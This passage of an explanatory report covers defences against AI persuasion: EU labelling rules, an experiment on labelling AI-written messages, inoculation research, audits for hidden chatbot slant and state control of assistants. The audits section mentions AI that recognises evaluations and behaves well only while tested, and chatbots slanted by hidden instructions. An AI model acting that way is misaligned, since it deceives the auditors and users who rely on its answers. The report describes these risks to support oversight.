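Developers could also change the systems themselves by instructing chatbots to argue accurately or by penalising recommenders for shifting their users' tastes. Both methods have worked in experiments, but only the company that runs the system can apply them, and doing so may reduce engagement.

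### Labels on AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated and deepfakes have had to carry labels, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AI output must also carry a machine-readable mark. Since 2 December, that rule has applied to systems already on the market, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The research institute Stanford HAI reports that two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would also have required labels, but neither passed.

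*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people discount an argument when they know AI wrote it. The researchers had GPT-4o write one message for each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They gave each of 1,601 Americans one message and said it came from an expert AI model, said it came from a human policy expert, or said nothing about its author.

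Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, a difference chance could easily explain (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). At the low end of that interval, the label would remove about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the effect. Participants had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those told that AI wrote the message believed it. The label made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

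The experiment is only a partial test of labels. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had firm views on, and the word "expert" may have made the AI seem more authoritative. Older participants changed their views by about 3 points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert. In the group without a label, 31% guessed that AI wrote the message.

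Labels may matter more for pictures and recordings than for text. An argument for paying athletes is no better or worse if AI wrote it, but a video of a candidate taking a bribe is worthless as evidence if AI made it. The people most likely to make such a video are the least likely to label it. The AI Act's labelling duty is easier to avoid for text, which is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

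### Warning people in advance

Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade may work better than telling them that it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing this purpose roughly halved the chatbot's effect. But such warnings failed against advertisements tailored to personality and against slanted autocomplete.

Psychologists have developed a stronger kind of warning called inoculation. Inoculating people means telling them that someone will try to mislead them, showing them a weak version of the argument and explaining what is wrong with it. Before a vote on the toll, for example, a city might show residents a post claiming that tolls always ruin shops, and point out that it cites only one closed bakery. In *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), John Banas and Stephen Rains combined dozens of experiments and found an average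 effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average inoculated person resists better than about two-thirds of people who had no preparation.

The effect is smaller outside the laboratory. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). Viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques when tested with a single question within a day or so.

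Protection against misinformation also fades. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. Reminders prolonged the protection by helping people remember what they had learned. A campaign of warnings, like a campaign of persuasion, therefore has to keep reaching people.

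Inoculation may also make people suspicious of everything. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with inoculation games and concluded that players had become more likely to call any news false, without getting better at telling true from false. This is a serious concern with chatbots, because most of their claims are accurate and a user who rejected them all would lose good information. A government could also use the method to teach its citizens to distrust truthful foreign reporting.

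### Audits for hidden slant

An audit checks a chatbot's answers for slant, which is much easier than measuring the slant's effect on people. Suppose an even-handed assistant would mention the costs of a toll before its benefits in half its answers. If a hidden instruction raises that share to 60%, an auditor needs about 200 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a rise to 51% takes about 20,000 answers, which a computer can collect quickly. Detecting a one-point change in voters' opinions would take tens of thousands of survey participants, who are much harder to find.

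Even-handedness is hard to define. A fair chatbot would not necessarily mention costs first in half of its answers, for example. Auditors can partly avoid this problem by comparing a chatbot's answers with one another. They can swap the names of the parties in a question, ask it in two languages as Waight and colleagues did, or repeat last month's questions to see whether the answers have changed. A sudden change with no news to explain it would be suspicious even if nobody agreed on the right answer.

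A company could give auditors different answers from everyone else. The Commission's guidelines mention AI that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends. Answers also depend on how someone reaches the model. In the study of the midterm races, the developer versions of Grok and ChatGPT gave different answers from the consumer versions. An auditor would learn more by having many ordinary users ask questions from their own accounts, as the researchers at Princeton did with ChatGPT.

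Finding the cause of a slant requires access to hidden instructions and training data. The AI Office can demand technical documents from the makers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have a yearly independent audit, but each platform chooses and pays its auditor. The Act also gives outside researchers a right to data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

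### When the government controls the supplier

All these measures depend on a regulator that wants to stop the manipulation. If a government runs the dominant assistant, or can tell the company running it what the assistant should say, government officials would have to investigate and punish themselves.

The AI Act covers public bodies as well as companies, but each member state decides whether its own authorities can be fined and by how much. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security. A national government in the EU faces the Commission, the EU's courts and a press it may not control, and any of them could expose a slanted public assistant. A government that already controlled its courts and broadcasters would face less risk of exposure at home, and EU proceedings against it could take years.

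China's rules protect people from manipulation by chatbot companies but not by the state. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the aims of the rules on companion chatbots, alongside individual rights. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content calling for the overthrow of the state. A companion chatbot in China could therefore let users leave whenever they like and warn them about overuse, but still give them the official account of a protest.

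Researchers abroad can document such a slant by questioning the chatbot and publishing what they find, but the government can block the publication along with rival assistants. Citizens could download an uncensored model and run it privately, which is harder to stop than access to a foreign website. However, when Chen and Yang gave Beijing students free access to the open internet, about half never used it.

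The more dependable restraints must be in place before a government gains this control over AI assistants. They include courts it can't dismiss, several suppliers with different owners, and public access to the instructions given to any assistant the state provides. Each limits a government that accepts the law. Under a government that doesn't, people may still repeat what the assistant tells them without believing it, but Kuran's work on hidden opposition suggests that such outward agreement can keep a government in power for a long time.
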